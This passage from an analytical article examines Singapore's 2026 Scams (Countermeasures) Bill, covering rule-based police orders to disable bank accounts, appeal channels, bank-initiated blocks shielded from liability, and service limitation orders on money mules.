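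The burden shifts to the account holder, who may be innocent. The Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) also lets the police order a bank to disable every account that meets certain conditions, such as a certain number of transactions in a given period or any dealings with a particular account, without naming the accounts. The police must have reason to believe, not merely suspect, that such accounts are likely to be involved in scams. The clause doesn't require anyone to check each match before the bank acts. This is another fixed trigger, with heavier consequences than a day's wait. A shopkeeper whose customer paid with stolen money could easily meet a badly drawn condition, as Thai traders found in 2025.

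Anyone whose account the police disable can appeal to the Commissioner, who can pass the case to a superintendent. The account holder can also ask for money for daily expenses. One MP, Elysa Chen, suggested an appeal channel outside the police or a fixed deadline for decisions. In his wrap-up speech (2026), Goh promised details of the appeal process, including its timeline, before the orders come into use. He also warned that scammers would coach the people who lend them accounts on how to win an appeal.

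Banks can also block an account without a police order. The law protects a bank from civil liability for a block of up to 30 days if it acts on information from the police, in good faith and with reasonable care. The customer can then complain only to the bank, at least at first, even though the bank made the decision and isn't liable for the loss. Customers have less protection this way than under a police order, and Goh encouraged banks not to wait for one.

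The police tested the underlying information sharing with several banks. For each suspicious account the police shared, the banks found on average one more. Goh presented this as evidence that sharing works, and it may be, but he didn't say how many of the extra accounts belonged to criminals. Several MPs asked the government to publish the number of orders and appeals, and he said it would consider the idea.

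The same law lets the police impose "service limitation orders" of up to three years on people they suspect will use a service, such as online banking, for scams. Goh said the police would use them only against "mules", who lend or sell their accounts, and that first-time mules would generally get one-year orders. Mules would lose access to online banking and cash machines but could still use a bank counter and receive their wages. A scam victim under a restriction order, by contrast, has to ask the police for access to money for living expenses.
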